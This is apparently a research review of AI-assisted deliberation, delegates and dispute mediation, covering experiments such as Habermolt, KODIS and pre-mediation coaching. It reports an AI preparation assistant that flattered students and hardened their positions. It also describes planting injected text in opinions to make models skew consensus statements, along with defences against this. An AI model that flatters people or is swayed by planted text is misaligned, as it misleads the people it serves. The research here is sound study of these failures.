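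The result therefore depends heavily on how the software groups people. If it put person 4 in a separate group, the score for the vans would fall to 0.17, barely ahead of the 0.14 for closing the street. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and was able to recalculate the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them. His number matched the one Polis had reported in 70 cases and was higher in most of the others. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so its groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived, and nobody can reproduce them from the data it exports. It also always divides participants into at least two groups. A Polis report of two camps is therefore weak evidence that the public was divided that way.

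*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis was not designed for this kind of vote, and that the choice of clustering method is hard to justify. The missing votes in the table may matter more. Gelauff found that the typical participant voted on only about 15% of the available statements in conversations where organisers let in many new ones. Most of that person's row would then be filled with averages of other people's votes.

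Participants also vote only on what the software shows them. Its usual formula favours new statements, statements that separate the groups, and statements people agree with. If two statements are otherwise alike, one with ten agreements is 121 times as likely to be shown next as one with ten disagreements. This saves people's time, but an unpopular proposal is soon rarely shown. In Gelauff's data, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. It is unclear how much of this comes from the formula. A software bug switched the weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using those months as a natural experiment.

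People write all the statements and cast all the votes in Polis, while the software chooses which statements each person sees and works out where people agree. Neither the participants nor the software bargains, so nobody rewrites the proposal about vans to win over person 4. The most popular statements may not form a coherent plan, since people can support both lower taxes and better services. Polis is most useful when people don't realise how much they already agree on, as in the assurance game. It may not be the best method even for that purpose. Gelauff cites a randomized trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

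### Helping people talk to each other

Other tools leave the discussion to people and try to improve it. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested an early one in October 2022 with 1,574 Americans. They paired people who disagreed about gun laws to chat online. In some pairs, one person got help from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Before some of that person's messages went out, the model offered three new versions: one restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

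Writers accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. In chats long enough for at least one suggestion, their partners rated the conversation about four percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. The partners were also more willing to respect opponents' views in general, by 2.5 points, or by about six in chats that reached the full four suggestions. The writers also became more respectful of opponents, but they did not enjoy the conversation more. Views on gun laws moved no more than in the unassisted chats, as the team had intended. The team found no lasting effect when it contacted participants again nearly three months later.

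The model changed only the tone of what people wrote, and people kept control of the content. But a partner who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may feel understood because of a sentence that the model wrote and the sender merely clicked on. If everyone had such an assistant, these phrases would be weaker evidence that the sender had been listening.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) addresses another weakness of online debate, that participants are seldom typical of the public. A bot supplied arguments that might otherwise be missing and broadened the discussion even when people knew it was an AI.

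Revel and colleagues used AI to prepare people for a discussion, but not during it. The idea comes from *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* and responds to people's known tendency, when thinking alone, to collect reasons for what they already believe. The team recruited Americans to discuss one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. After reading a short neutral briefing, each participant spent seven minutes on one of three activities.

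- Some people chatted with an AI that asked about their reasons, helped them separate what they knew from what they assumed, and invited them to consider how an opponent might think.
- Others answered much the same questions in writing, without any AI.
- The rest watched an unrelated video.

The AI had instructions to keep to two or three sentences, to avoid praising or criticising anyone's position, and not to try to change people's minds. It could ask someone to explain step by step how a policy would work, because people who try this often realise they understand the policy less well than they thought. Each participant then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with two others who had done the same activity. In all, 1,173 people in 391 groups finished the experiment.

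The main outcome was a score on the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed to study parliamentary debates. It has seven parts:

- whether a message engages with what others have said
- how fully it justifies its position
- whether its reasons appeal to the common good
- how respectfully it treats the groups a policy affects
- how respectfully it treats other people's proposals
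- how respectfully it treats opposing arguments
- whether it tries to build agreement

"I'm against it" scores zero for justification, while a message with two complete reasons scores the maximum of three. The team added up the component scores for each relevant message, then averaged the totals across each group's discussion.

Groups whose members had talked to the AI scored higher than groups that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and groups that had reflected without help (*d* = 0.27), where *d* is the difference between average scores in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.31 means that about 62% of the AI-prepared groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if the preparation had made no difference. Reflection without AI had no detectable effect on the discussion.

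The benefit appeared in groups that contained both supporters and opponents of the policy (*d* = 0.38 compared with the video), which is encouraging for a tool meant to help people who disagree. There was almost no benefit in the 88 groups without opposing views. Compared with unassisted reflection, the clearest gain in the discussion was in how well people justified their positions. The gains in respect for opposing arguments and in efforts to build agreement could be due to chance.

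The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, coached the participants and then scored their messages, so it may have given higher scores to habits it had just encouraged. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores (correlation 0.88). People also scored 108 messages, and their total scores for the relevant ones had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's. But there was hardly any correlation on respect for groups, partly because most messages got the same mark. The results would be more convincing if people scored all the discussions without knowing how each group had prepared.

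Before the discussion, people who had talked to the AI reported slightly more empathy for opponents, and a better grasp of their reasons, than people who had reflected alone. By the end, most differences between the three conditions had faded. Total opinion change was also about the same in each, but came earlier with the AI. While talking to it, 30% of people changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those watching the video. Revel and colleagues suggest that the AI gave people some of the benefit of a discussion before it began.

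In this design, people have to understand each other and find any compromise largely on their own. One participant in a discussion of Medicaid suggested that people who were ill could do 10 to 15 hours of undemanding volunteering, which is the kind of proposal a mediator might make. But the groups did not have to decide anything, so the experiment does not show whether better discussions lead to better agreements. Everyone in a group had also prepared the same way, whereas in a real meeting perhaps one person in three would have. That person might improve the discussion for everyone or simply argue more effectively.

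### Sending an AI delegate

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues for tools like these, which make it easier to take part without replacing people's judgment with a machine's. AI delegates go further by stating a person's views or deliberating in that person's place. They appeal mainly because they save time, since few people can attend every meeting that affects them.

Habermolt is a public website where such delegates deliberate with one another. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Its co-authors include Bakker, who led the 2022 work at DeepMind, and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

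1. The delegate interviews its user and writes what it learns into a *memory*, a text document that it uses in every later discussion.
2. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where the memory seems to give it enough to go on. The user does not have to be there, or even know about it. A user can also send the delegate to a particular discussion, and then it first asks about that topic.
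3. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf. If it finds that an important position is missing, it can also propose a group statement.
4. It ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner.

Discussions have no rounds and no fixed end. When someone's delegate proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner.

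Users of the Habermas Machine vote on the finalists themselves, but in Habermolt the delegate's ranking counts as the user's vote, so users have to notice and correct any mistakes. They can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement the delegate has proposed. Once a week they receive an email about the recent delegate action that a language model judged most likely to misrepresent them.

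Of 91 people whose delegates ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. This matters because there are signs that the delegates were inaccurate. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The delegates were probably giving opinions the language model would produce for anyone, though the comparison included only 33 opinions from topic interviews.

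When a user corrects a delegate, the change is saved to memory and affects future discussions, but opinions the delegate has already submitted elsewhere stay the same. A user whose delegate has been active in many discussions could have dozens of old opinions to find and fix. The site also does not ask whether the delegate made a mistake or the user has changed their mind.

Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements in ten discussions with those from nine other methods. Two language models judged which statements best represented the users. Habermolt's did best, but they were vague, averaging 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both widely representative and specific, but the two judges disagreed on this. One rated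 the specific statements as poor representations of people's views, while the other rated them almost as representative as Habermolt's. No users took part in the comparison.

The evidence on what people think of delegation is better. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending a delegate to such a discussion after an interview, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants thought the first two methods were about equally fair. They generally said that their delegate had represented them accurately, although one felt the delegate had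 been "steamrolled". None of the methods involved talking with other people, and participants split evenly when asked to compare doing that with sending a delegate.

A delegate's influence also depended on its instructions. In 5,947 discussions among AI agents representing invented people, Anthis and colleagues found that the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their delegate was told to write more, cooperate less or state exact figures. Exaggerating the figures also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Delegates using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those using Mistral Large the least. If people brought their own delegates, those with better models could get more of what they wanted.

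A delegate can also represent someone with a long public record. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, describes a simulation in which AI agents, each built from a Swiss lawmaker's legislative records, deliberate with agents from the same party through an AI mediator. The simulation tests whether the resulting statements cover more of the views within a party than its official communications do, but not whether the lawmakers themselves would accept those statements.

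An earlier experiment in the thesis shows that delegates can learn something about individuals. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies taken from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models fine-tuned on some of these choices predicted the rest better than did the simple rule that people always prefer policies from their own side's candidate. But a model that can predict a choice between two policies may not be able to predict when someone would give way in an argument.

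People who use delegates give an interview and can make corrections, but seldom do. The delegate states their views, makes the concessions and, in Habermolt, casts the vote. People also lose some, though perhaps not all, of the chance to be persuaded by what they hear. In the budget experiment, people's preferred budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points when a delegate spoke for them, compared with 15.4 when they spoke themselves. Some of both shifts may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give exactly the same figures twice.

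### Would the people have agreed?

Jarrett and colleagues proposed a demanding standard for delegates: the group should reach the same decision as it would have if the people had been there. In the closest test so far, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, AI agents agreed far more often than the 100 human groups they imitated.

The groups had worked on the Wason selection task. Four cards might show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants must decide which ones to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many people miss the 7. Each agent had one participant's first answer but no record of the discussion that followed.

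Among the 45 groups in which every person spoke, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement. Agents using a language model in its ordinary chat mode did so in 85% of cases, and agents using the same model in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, did so in 96%. The gaps hardly changed in a second comparison that used only the answers people had submitted.

Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. When ordinary words replaced the letters and numbers on the cards, so that the model could not just recall a famous puzzle, the reasoning agents still agreed in nearly every group, but in 74% of groups they agreed on a wrong answer. Discussion made agents agree more often, including on wrong answers. With the original cards, agents in chat mode agreed on a wrong answer in 5% of groups when they could not see each other's messages and in 32% when they could.

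Telling agents to stay true to their role reduced the excess agreement, but reminding them of their starting answer at every turn did not reduce it further. This result counts against designs that rely on memory to keep delegates faithful.

The experiment is only an indirect test of Habermolt, where delegates write and rank statements without back-and-forth discussion. The direction of the error may also depend on the subject. In a small trial with five groups of students discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents converged less than the people did. Anthis and colleagues saw the opposite when their agents discussed open questions of AI policy. Every group had agreed by the earliest point the discussion could end, so the team switched to a budget-division task that forced the agents to disagree. There is therefore no simple correction, such as subtracting 40 points from the delegates'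 reported level of agreement.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared AI agents with participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll. It found that a simulation can look like a deliberation without matching the population's views, and that even doing both wouldn't show that agents change their positions because of what the others say. It therefore separates two uses of simulated discussion: finding arguments and predicting what a public would conclude. A delegate's argument is useful if people find it convincing, but a prediction that people would agree needs checking against what they decide.

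## AI mediators in disputes between two parties

A mediator in a dispute must do more than write a statement both parties can endorse. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) describes mediation as a voluntary and private process in which a neutral person helps the parties reach their own settlement. Because the parties do the negotiating, the mediator has to judge when to step in. Anger can end the talks at any moment. Disputes also usually involve several issues, so the best settlement may be one in which each party gives way on some issues in return for gains on others.

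The Habermas Machine, whose participants never talk to each other, does none of these jobs. Disputes also differ from most discussions of public policy because either side can walk away, so researchers can count how often negotiations end without a deal (an impasse).

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Much of the research uses a dispute designed for online role-play in *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025). A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes the listing was accurate and does not allow refunds. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The two players read different accounts of what happened, so they disagree about the facts as well as the remedy. They argue by text about the refund, the two reviews and who should apologize.

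More than 4,000 people from over 75 countries took part. About 18% of the disputes between two people ended with someone walking out, compared with 3.5% in a similar exercise where people were only trying to make a deal. Anger probably explains part of the difference. In deal-making, the other side often takes an angry message as a sign that the sender has reached their limit and gives ground, but in a dispute the message tends to provoke more anger. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. When sellers responded angrily, buyers got angrier and the dispute was more likely to end in impasse. When sellers stayed calm, buyers tended to calm down too.

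In one especially hostile exchange, the players called each other liars and ended without a deal, even though their final offers were almost the same. Neither offer included a refund or an apology. The buyer proposed leaving both reviews up, and the seller proposed taking both down.

### Scoring a settlement

Before the argument starts, each player divides 100 points among the four issues to show how much each one matters. A deal is then worth

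*U* = *w*₁ℓ₁ + *w*₂ℓ₂ + *w*₃ℓ₃ + *w*₄ℓ₄

points to that player, where each *w* is the number of points the player gave an issue and each ℓ runs from 0, the player's worst result on that issue, to 1, the best. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides. The joint score is the sum of the buyer's and the seller's points. Players earn a larger bonus for a higher score of their own, which gives them some reason to pursue what they said they wanted.

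*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) used this task to test AI mediators in live disputes. The buyer always had the average preferences from the earlier KODIS disputes. The sellers set their own preferences, which averaged as follows.

| | Buyer's points | Seller's average points |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund** (buyer wants it, seller doesn't) | 57 | 38.9 |
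| **Buyer's review** (buyer wants it up, seller wants it down) | 14 | 30.3 |
| **Seller's review** (seller wants it up, buyer wants it down) | 16 | 15.7 |
| **Receiving an apology** | 13 | 15.1 |

If there is no refund and both reviews stay up, the buyer gets 14 points and the seller gets 38.9 + 15.7 = 54.6. Other settlements compare with this one as follows.

| | Buyer | Seller | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
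| **Walk away** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **No refund, both reviews stay** | 14 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| **No refund, both reviews withdrawn** | 16 | 69.2 | 85.2 |
| **Full refund, both reviews withdrawn** | 73 | 30.3 | 103.3 |
| **Partial refund, both reviews withdrawn, both apologize** | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |

Both sides do better with any of these deals than by walking away, but a deal with a higher joint score can still be worse for one of them. Replacing "no refund, both reviews stay" with "full refund, both reviews withdrawn" raises the joint score by 34.7 points and lowers the seller's score by 24.3. A mediator that aimed only to maximize the joint score would urge the seller to accept the lower score.

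If the hostile pair had average preferences, both would have done better with the seller's final offer, which was to withdraw both reviews without a refund, than with the buyer's, which was to leave both reviews up without a refund. A partial refund with apologies would have improved on the buyer's offer by much more for both of them.

Researchers also need to know how much room for trading a dispute offers. Hale and Gratch measure this with integrative potential, which depends on how far the two sides' priorities differ. If **b** and **s** are the lists of points that the buyer and seller gave the four issues, then

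*IP* = 1 − (**b** · **s**) / (|**b**| |**s**|)

The score is 0 if both sides divide their points in the same way and 1 if no issue matters to both. With the averages above, **b** · **s** is 57 × 38.9 + 14 × 30.3 + 16 × 15.7 + 13 × 15.1, or about 3,089. The product of the two lists' lengths is about 3,353, so the integrative potential is 1 − 3,089/3,353, or only about 0.08.

Individual sellers varied a lot. A seller who gave 70 points to getting the buyer's review withdrawn and 10 to each of the other issues would have an integrative potential of 0.59 with this buyer. A full refund with both reviews withdrawn would give the buyer 73 points and the seller 70.

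The measure is fairly crude. Even at 0.08, the table contains a deal worth over 50 joint points more than "no refund, both reviews stay". Much of that gain comes from the apologies, because this scoring gives points to the person who receives an apology and takes none from the person who makes it. Two people with identical priorities, and so no integrative potential, could still gain by apologizing to each other.

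### One model to decide, another to write

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 Americans to play sellers. Of these, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. GPT-4o played the buyer every time, though the sellers learned this only afterwards. The researchers chose an AI buyer because they wanted disputes that would need a mediator, and many human buyers never get angry.

The AI mediator used two models. After each message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini read the conversation and rated from 1 to 10 whether a mediator should step in. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both parties. This kept delays short because the slower model ran only when an intervention was needed. The researchers had tested several thresholds on old KODIS disputes, and a threshold of 7 had produced more interventions in the ones that ended in impasse.

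The instructions listed five reasons to step in: the conflict was escalating, the parties were deadlocked, they had misunderstood each other, one of them was making an unreasonable demand, or someone had asked for help. They also discouraged stepping in at every turn. The human mediators, recruited online like the sellers, had the same instructions. They earned a bonus if the parties agreed, and a larger one if the deal achieved more of the possible joint gains. Both the AI and the human mediators could see how the buyer and seller had divided their points. The AI stepped in about seven times per dispute and the humans about six.

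### Calmer messages and more proposals

The clearest effect was on negative emotions. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in each message, and the researchers combined anger, fear and sadness into one score from 0 to 1. The sellers' average score fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. It did not reliably fall after the human mediators' messages.

People often cool down on their own after an outburst, so Hale and Gratch also had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not reliably fall at those points, so the AI mediator's messages probably did have a calming effect. But the effect was small, and the emotion ratings were rough. They correlated with people's ratings of the same messages at 0.58 for anger and almost zero for fear. The comparison also covers only the messages on either side of an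 intervention, so it doesn't show how long the calm lasted.

The AI mediator also proposed trades much more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one dispute, it offered the parties two packages. The buyer could apologize in return for the removal of the seller's review and a 20% store credit, or return the jersey for a full refund, after which both would post neutral updates. A human mediator in another dispute told the parties only that both would have to make some compromises.

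The model introduced the store credit, which wasn't one of the issues the parties had been told to settle, so a summary of their positions would not have included it. Proposals like this are fairly direct evidence that a language model can look for a trade. The Habermas Machine's statements usually don't provide such evidence.

### Did the proposals produce better deals?

Whether the proposals helped is less clear. As integrative potential rose, joint scores rose more with the AI mediator than with human mediators, as one would expect if the AI was better at finding trades. But this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .056). It was significant for the sellers' own points (*p* = .04) but not for the buyers' (*p* = .16).

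The joint score also combines how often the parties reached a deal with how good the deals were, because a walkout counted as zero. Walkouts ended 53% of all the disputes, so the AI mediator's advantage in disputes with more room for trading could come from fewer walkouts, better deals or both. This analysis left out the unmediated disputes, so it doesn't show that the AI mediator produced better results than no mediation.

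| | Disputes | Ended in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| **AI mediator** | 55 | 47.3% |
| **Human mediator** | 50 | 58.0% |
| **No mediator** | 59 | 54.2% |

The differences in impasse rates could easily be due to chance (*p* = .53), but the experiment included too few disputes to rule out a useful effect. The seven-point gap between the AI mediator and no mediator has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the AI might have prevented many impasses or caused some.

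The use of an AI buyer is another problem. A language model may accept a sensible proposal more readily than an angry customer would, and the mediator had only one human to calm in each dispute. Because the buyer's preferences were fixed, every dispute was over the same demands. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people.

The human mediators were novices, so they set a low standard. They proposed few trades even though they could see both sides' points and would earn more for a good deal. Professional mediators would presumably have used the same information better, although some avoid proposing terms on principle and prefer to help the parties find their own.

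The mediators were given both sides' preferences, and this matters most for judging cooperative intelligence. The task has only 48 possible settlements (three levels of refund, two choices for each review and four combinations of apologies). Anyone with both lists of points could score all 48 in a spreadsheet and pick one that suits both sides. A mediator in a real dispute has to find out what people want, and those people may have good reasons not to say. Even the sellers' own lists were an imperfect guide to what they wanted. When players restated their preferences after the dispute, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58.

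### When the mediator can't see what people want

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI mediators, turned real conflicts into 40 scenarios in eight areas, including healthcare, business and international relations. Language models played the disputants. The mediator could read the background and the conversation, but not the parties' priorities. The researchers kept only scenarios that had ended in impasse three times in a row without a mediator.

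Another model scored how close the parties came to agreement, from 0 to 1. The mediator's contribution was the share of the remaining disagreement that it removed:

Consensus gain = 100 × (*S*_with − *S*_without) / (1 − *S*_without)

If the parties reach 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the gain is 0.2/0.6, or about 33. The best of the eight mediators, GPT-5.4 mini, averaged 34.4. Gains were largest in disputes over transactions, averaging 41.3 across the eight models, and smallest in disputes within organisations, at 16.6. A refund dispute may therefore be one of the easier cases for an AI mediator. Every model did worse when both parties were quick to take offence.

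*SoCRATES* also suggests that AI mediators can step in quickly without saying much that is useful. The two models that responded most promptly when agreement slipped, Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B, had the lowest overall gains. In disputes over transactions, Qwen3-30B left the parties slightly further apart than they were without a mediator.

The eight mediators were all small or older models, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best models of December 2026 would do. Simulated disputants may also respond to a mediator differently than people do. Yun and colleagues did not measure whether the parties thought the process was fair.

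In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a mediator with people on both sides. Their 344 participants negotiated the sale of a web domain, a deal rather than a dispute. In half the experiment, the pair's agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each party in confidence and proposed a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. The model was given the pair's conversation but not their private instructions, so it had to ask about their interests, although participants could paste in parts of the instructions.

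Pairs adopted the proposal 87% of the time. It rarely changed the price and usually added other terms that people's own agreements almost never included. Participants who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the agreement was fairer.

This is better evidence of joint gains than the refund experiment provides. Each party could keep the existing deal, so the AI could not raise the total by making one of them worse off against their will. Older software had achieved much less. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals could have been better for both improved them with the software's help. That software made people go back to bargaining with each other, whereas the AI wrote a complete proposal for them to accept or reject.

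Some of the improvement may still be an artefact of the role-play, because it is easy to accept extra terms that nobody will ever have to carry out. The comparison pairs also had no second chance to improve their agreements, so simply inviting them to take another look might have produced part of the benefit. People who have just made a deal are easier to help than people who are accusing each other of fraud, and they may be more open about what they want because the price is already settled.

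### Preparing each side beforehand

Mediators often speak to each party separately before a joint meeting. In this stage, called pre-mediation, the parties work out what they want most and think about how the other side sees things. It takes time, and many mediators skip it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of mediators in civil cases and 61% in family cases had no substantive conversation with the parties before the first session.

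Bergen and Kraus built an AI system for this stage from four modules, all using GPT-4o. One predicts the person's priorities and mood, another holds the conversation, a third checks each message before the person sees it, and the fourth writes a report for the human mediator. The system talks to one party at a time and has no information about what the others want, so it can help someone prepare to trade but cannot find a trade between the parties.

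In the first study, 38 students prepared for an argument among three housemates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a human mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups. Neither group felt more ready to understand the other side after preparing. The AI inferred people's preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

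But the AI agreed with people too much. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the person had said, nearly twice the human mediators' rate, and some students complained that it was too positive. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues an average of 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. If the difference is real, the AI made students hold more firmly to their positions just before they had to compromise.

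The checking module rejected only 2.6% of messages and did not prevent this. Each friendly reply was harmless enough, but there were too many of them. For a second study, with 22 new students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to affirm people less, to challenge vague answers and to ask what they would do if their plan failed. The share of affirming messages fell to 17%, slightly below the human rate. Students still became more confident about negotiating, but the increase in their trust was no longer statistically reliable. The change was meant to make students more flexible, but the researchers do not report whether it did.

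No negotiation followed in either study, so it is unclear whether either version would have helped anyone reach a better deal. Both studies also relied mostly on students' own reports of how prepared they felt, and students could feel confident either because they understood the trade they needed to make or because the AI's replies affirmed that they were right.

Other tools help during the argument. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) describes a system that intervenes in couples' text conversations during a conflict and prompts them to use less blaming language. Eighteen couples tried it in both simulated and real conflicts. Support that showed empathy and helped people find their own words worked best, but the patterns differed between the two settings. This is another reason not to assume that role-played disputes, such as the one over a jersey, predict what happens in real ones.

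### Messages that look good to outsiders

The first evidence for AI mediators came from tests on invented disputes. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes and compared GPT-4o's interventions with those of people. Evaluators who did not know which was which rated GPT-4o's messages as good as or better than the human ones in 84% of cases, and better in 60%.

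In one dispute, someone wanted a picture of themselves removed from social media, and the poster refused and made fun of them. The human mediator told the poster to delete it because keeping it up was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which would presumably also have got the picture removed, without declaring anyone guilty.

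GPT-4o did only slightly better than humans at choosing a type of intervention, such as calming the parties or proposing a solution. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19. They rated GPT-4o's choice as good as or better than the human's in 62% of cases, but that figure includes ties. Co-authors of the paper wrote the human interventions, and none of them had experience in mediation or spoke English as a first language. Every dispute stopped after four messages, so the test could not show whether GPT-4o would step in at the right time or what would happen after it did.

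Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, also studied when a mediator should step in. They had GPT-4 read 1,782 KODIS disputes one exchange at a time and rate the need for a mediator. It gave higher ratings to disputes that ended in impasse (5.5 out of 10 on average) than to those that ended in agreement (3.2). When 106 people compared an intervention by GPT-4 with one by a novice, 71 thought GPT-4's would do more to resolve the dispute.

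The same paper reports 98 disputes in which a novice mediated live between two people. Disputes had better outcomes when the novice stepped in at about the same points as a language model would have. Impasse rates were 11% for the half of novices whose timing was closest to the model's and 29% for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. Easy disputes may also explain some of the difference. When two people are getting on well, the novice and the model will both tend to stay quiet, so their timing will match, and the dispute will probably end in agreement whatever the mediator does.

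Outsiders had preferred AI interventions by two to one, but in a later live experiment, Hale and Gratch could not show that an AI mediator reduced walkouts. Outsiders' preferences may therefore not predict how well a message works on the people in the dispute.

In fully simulated mediation, language models play the disputants as well as the mediator. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations of 330 real civil disputes from China. Simulation lets researchers change one factor at a time, such as how stubborn a party is or whether the mediator can look up the law, which would be nearly impossible in confidential real cases. Legal experts compared simulated and human mediations of 20 disputes and mostly found them equally good. They preferred the simulated mediator's first proposal in half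 the cases and the human's in a tenth, but they preferred the human more often on awareness of fairness. Language models also decided whether the disputants accepted each settlement, so the success rates do not show what the real parties would have accepted.

### Against professional mediators

As of December 2026, no team appears to have published a live test comparing an AI mediator with professional mediators. Bergen and Kraus come closest, because they describe the human mediators in their first study as professional. But they give no details of the mediators' experience, and the comparison covered only a short preparatory conversation.

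In *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) had two teams of specialists at the Institute for Integrated Transitions, a peacebuilding organisation, score six language models' answers to questions about conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. They concluded that the models gave dangerous advice because they skipped checks that any human mediator would consider essential. The answers date from June 2025, so newer models may do better. The test also concerned advice to one person, whereas a mediator has to keep two opposing parties talking.

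A live comparison of human and AI mediators would need real disputants on both sides, and neither mediator should get a list of their preferences. Researchers could assign some disputes to professional mediators and others to an AI, then count settlements and ask each party whether the deal was better than their alternative. Companies that already settle disputes online would be well placed to run this trial. They could also check a few months later whether the refund had arrived and the reviews had been taken down.

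## Negotiation when people have reasons to mislead or back out

Conflicting interests make AI mediation harder because they give people reasons to lie about what they want and to break the deal afterwards. Experiments on AI-mediated deliberation mostly avoid both problems, since participants gain little by lying and have no agreement to carry out. In a wage negotiation or a divorce, each side gains if the mediator overestimates its needs.

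### Exaggerating to a consensus system

Systems that add up scores are easy to manipulate. Suppose five people rate two drafts from 1 to 7. Four of them give draft X a 5 and draft Y a 4, while the fifth gives X a 3 and Y a 5. X wins by 23 points to 21. If the fifth person exaggerates and gives X a 1 and Y a 7, Y wins by 23 to 21. Rankings prevent this, because the most the fifth person can do is put Y first, and X still wins by 4 to 1. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the Habermas Machine's designers suggest that their 2022 system, which added up scores, may have been more open to such exaggeration.

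People can still have reasons to lie when they submit rankings. In the earlier seven-person election between A, B and A′, B won under the Schulze method. But suppose the two people who ranked the options A′, A, B had pretended to prefer A to A′. Then A, which they both preferred to B, would have beaten each rival by 4 to 3 and won.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty. If a rule uses rankings, leaves nothing to chance and lets at least three options win, then either one particular person always decides the result or someone will sometimes do better by ranking dishonestly. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. Lying well requires a good guess about how others will vote, and members of a Habermas Machine group don't see each other's rankings beforehand. Median rules avoid this problem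 when the options lie along a line, as budgets do, and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite, but paragraphs of prose can rarely be ordered this way.

Written opinions are probably easier to manipulate than votes, because the Habermas Machine uses them both to draft statements and to predict how people will rank them. In the earlier tax example, the five opinions averaged 0.6 on the scale from opposed to in favour. If the system put its statement at the average, the person at 0.4 could pull it down to 0.52 by writing like someone at 0. If everyone exaggerated, with two people at 0 and three at 1, the statement would return to 0.6, but the mediator could no longer learn from the opinions what anyone would accept.

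Critiques could also reward exaggeration. They gave minorities more weight in Tessler and colleagues' experiments, so people might gain by pretending to be disappointed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) suggests that critiques may offer some protection, because other members can challenge a skewed statement. It adds that a very extreme opinion might have extra influence and that nobody had fully tested the machine's robustness.

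Published tests have mostly looked at other kinds of manipulation. In tests described in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, researchers took opinions from a 2023 British experiment and planted text in them to make general-purpose language models amplify one view, drop another or change the subject. They then checked whether the models' statements still sided with the majority. The researchers substantially reduced the errors by detecting suspicious text, giving the model the opinions in a more structured form and training it further.

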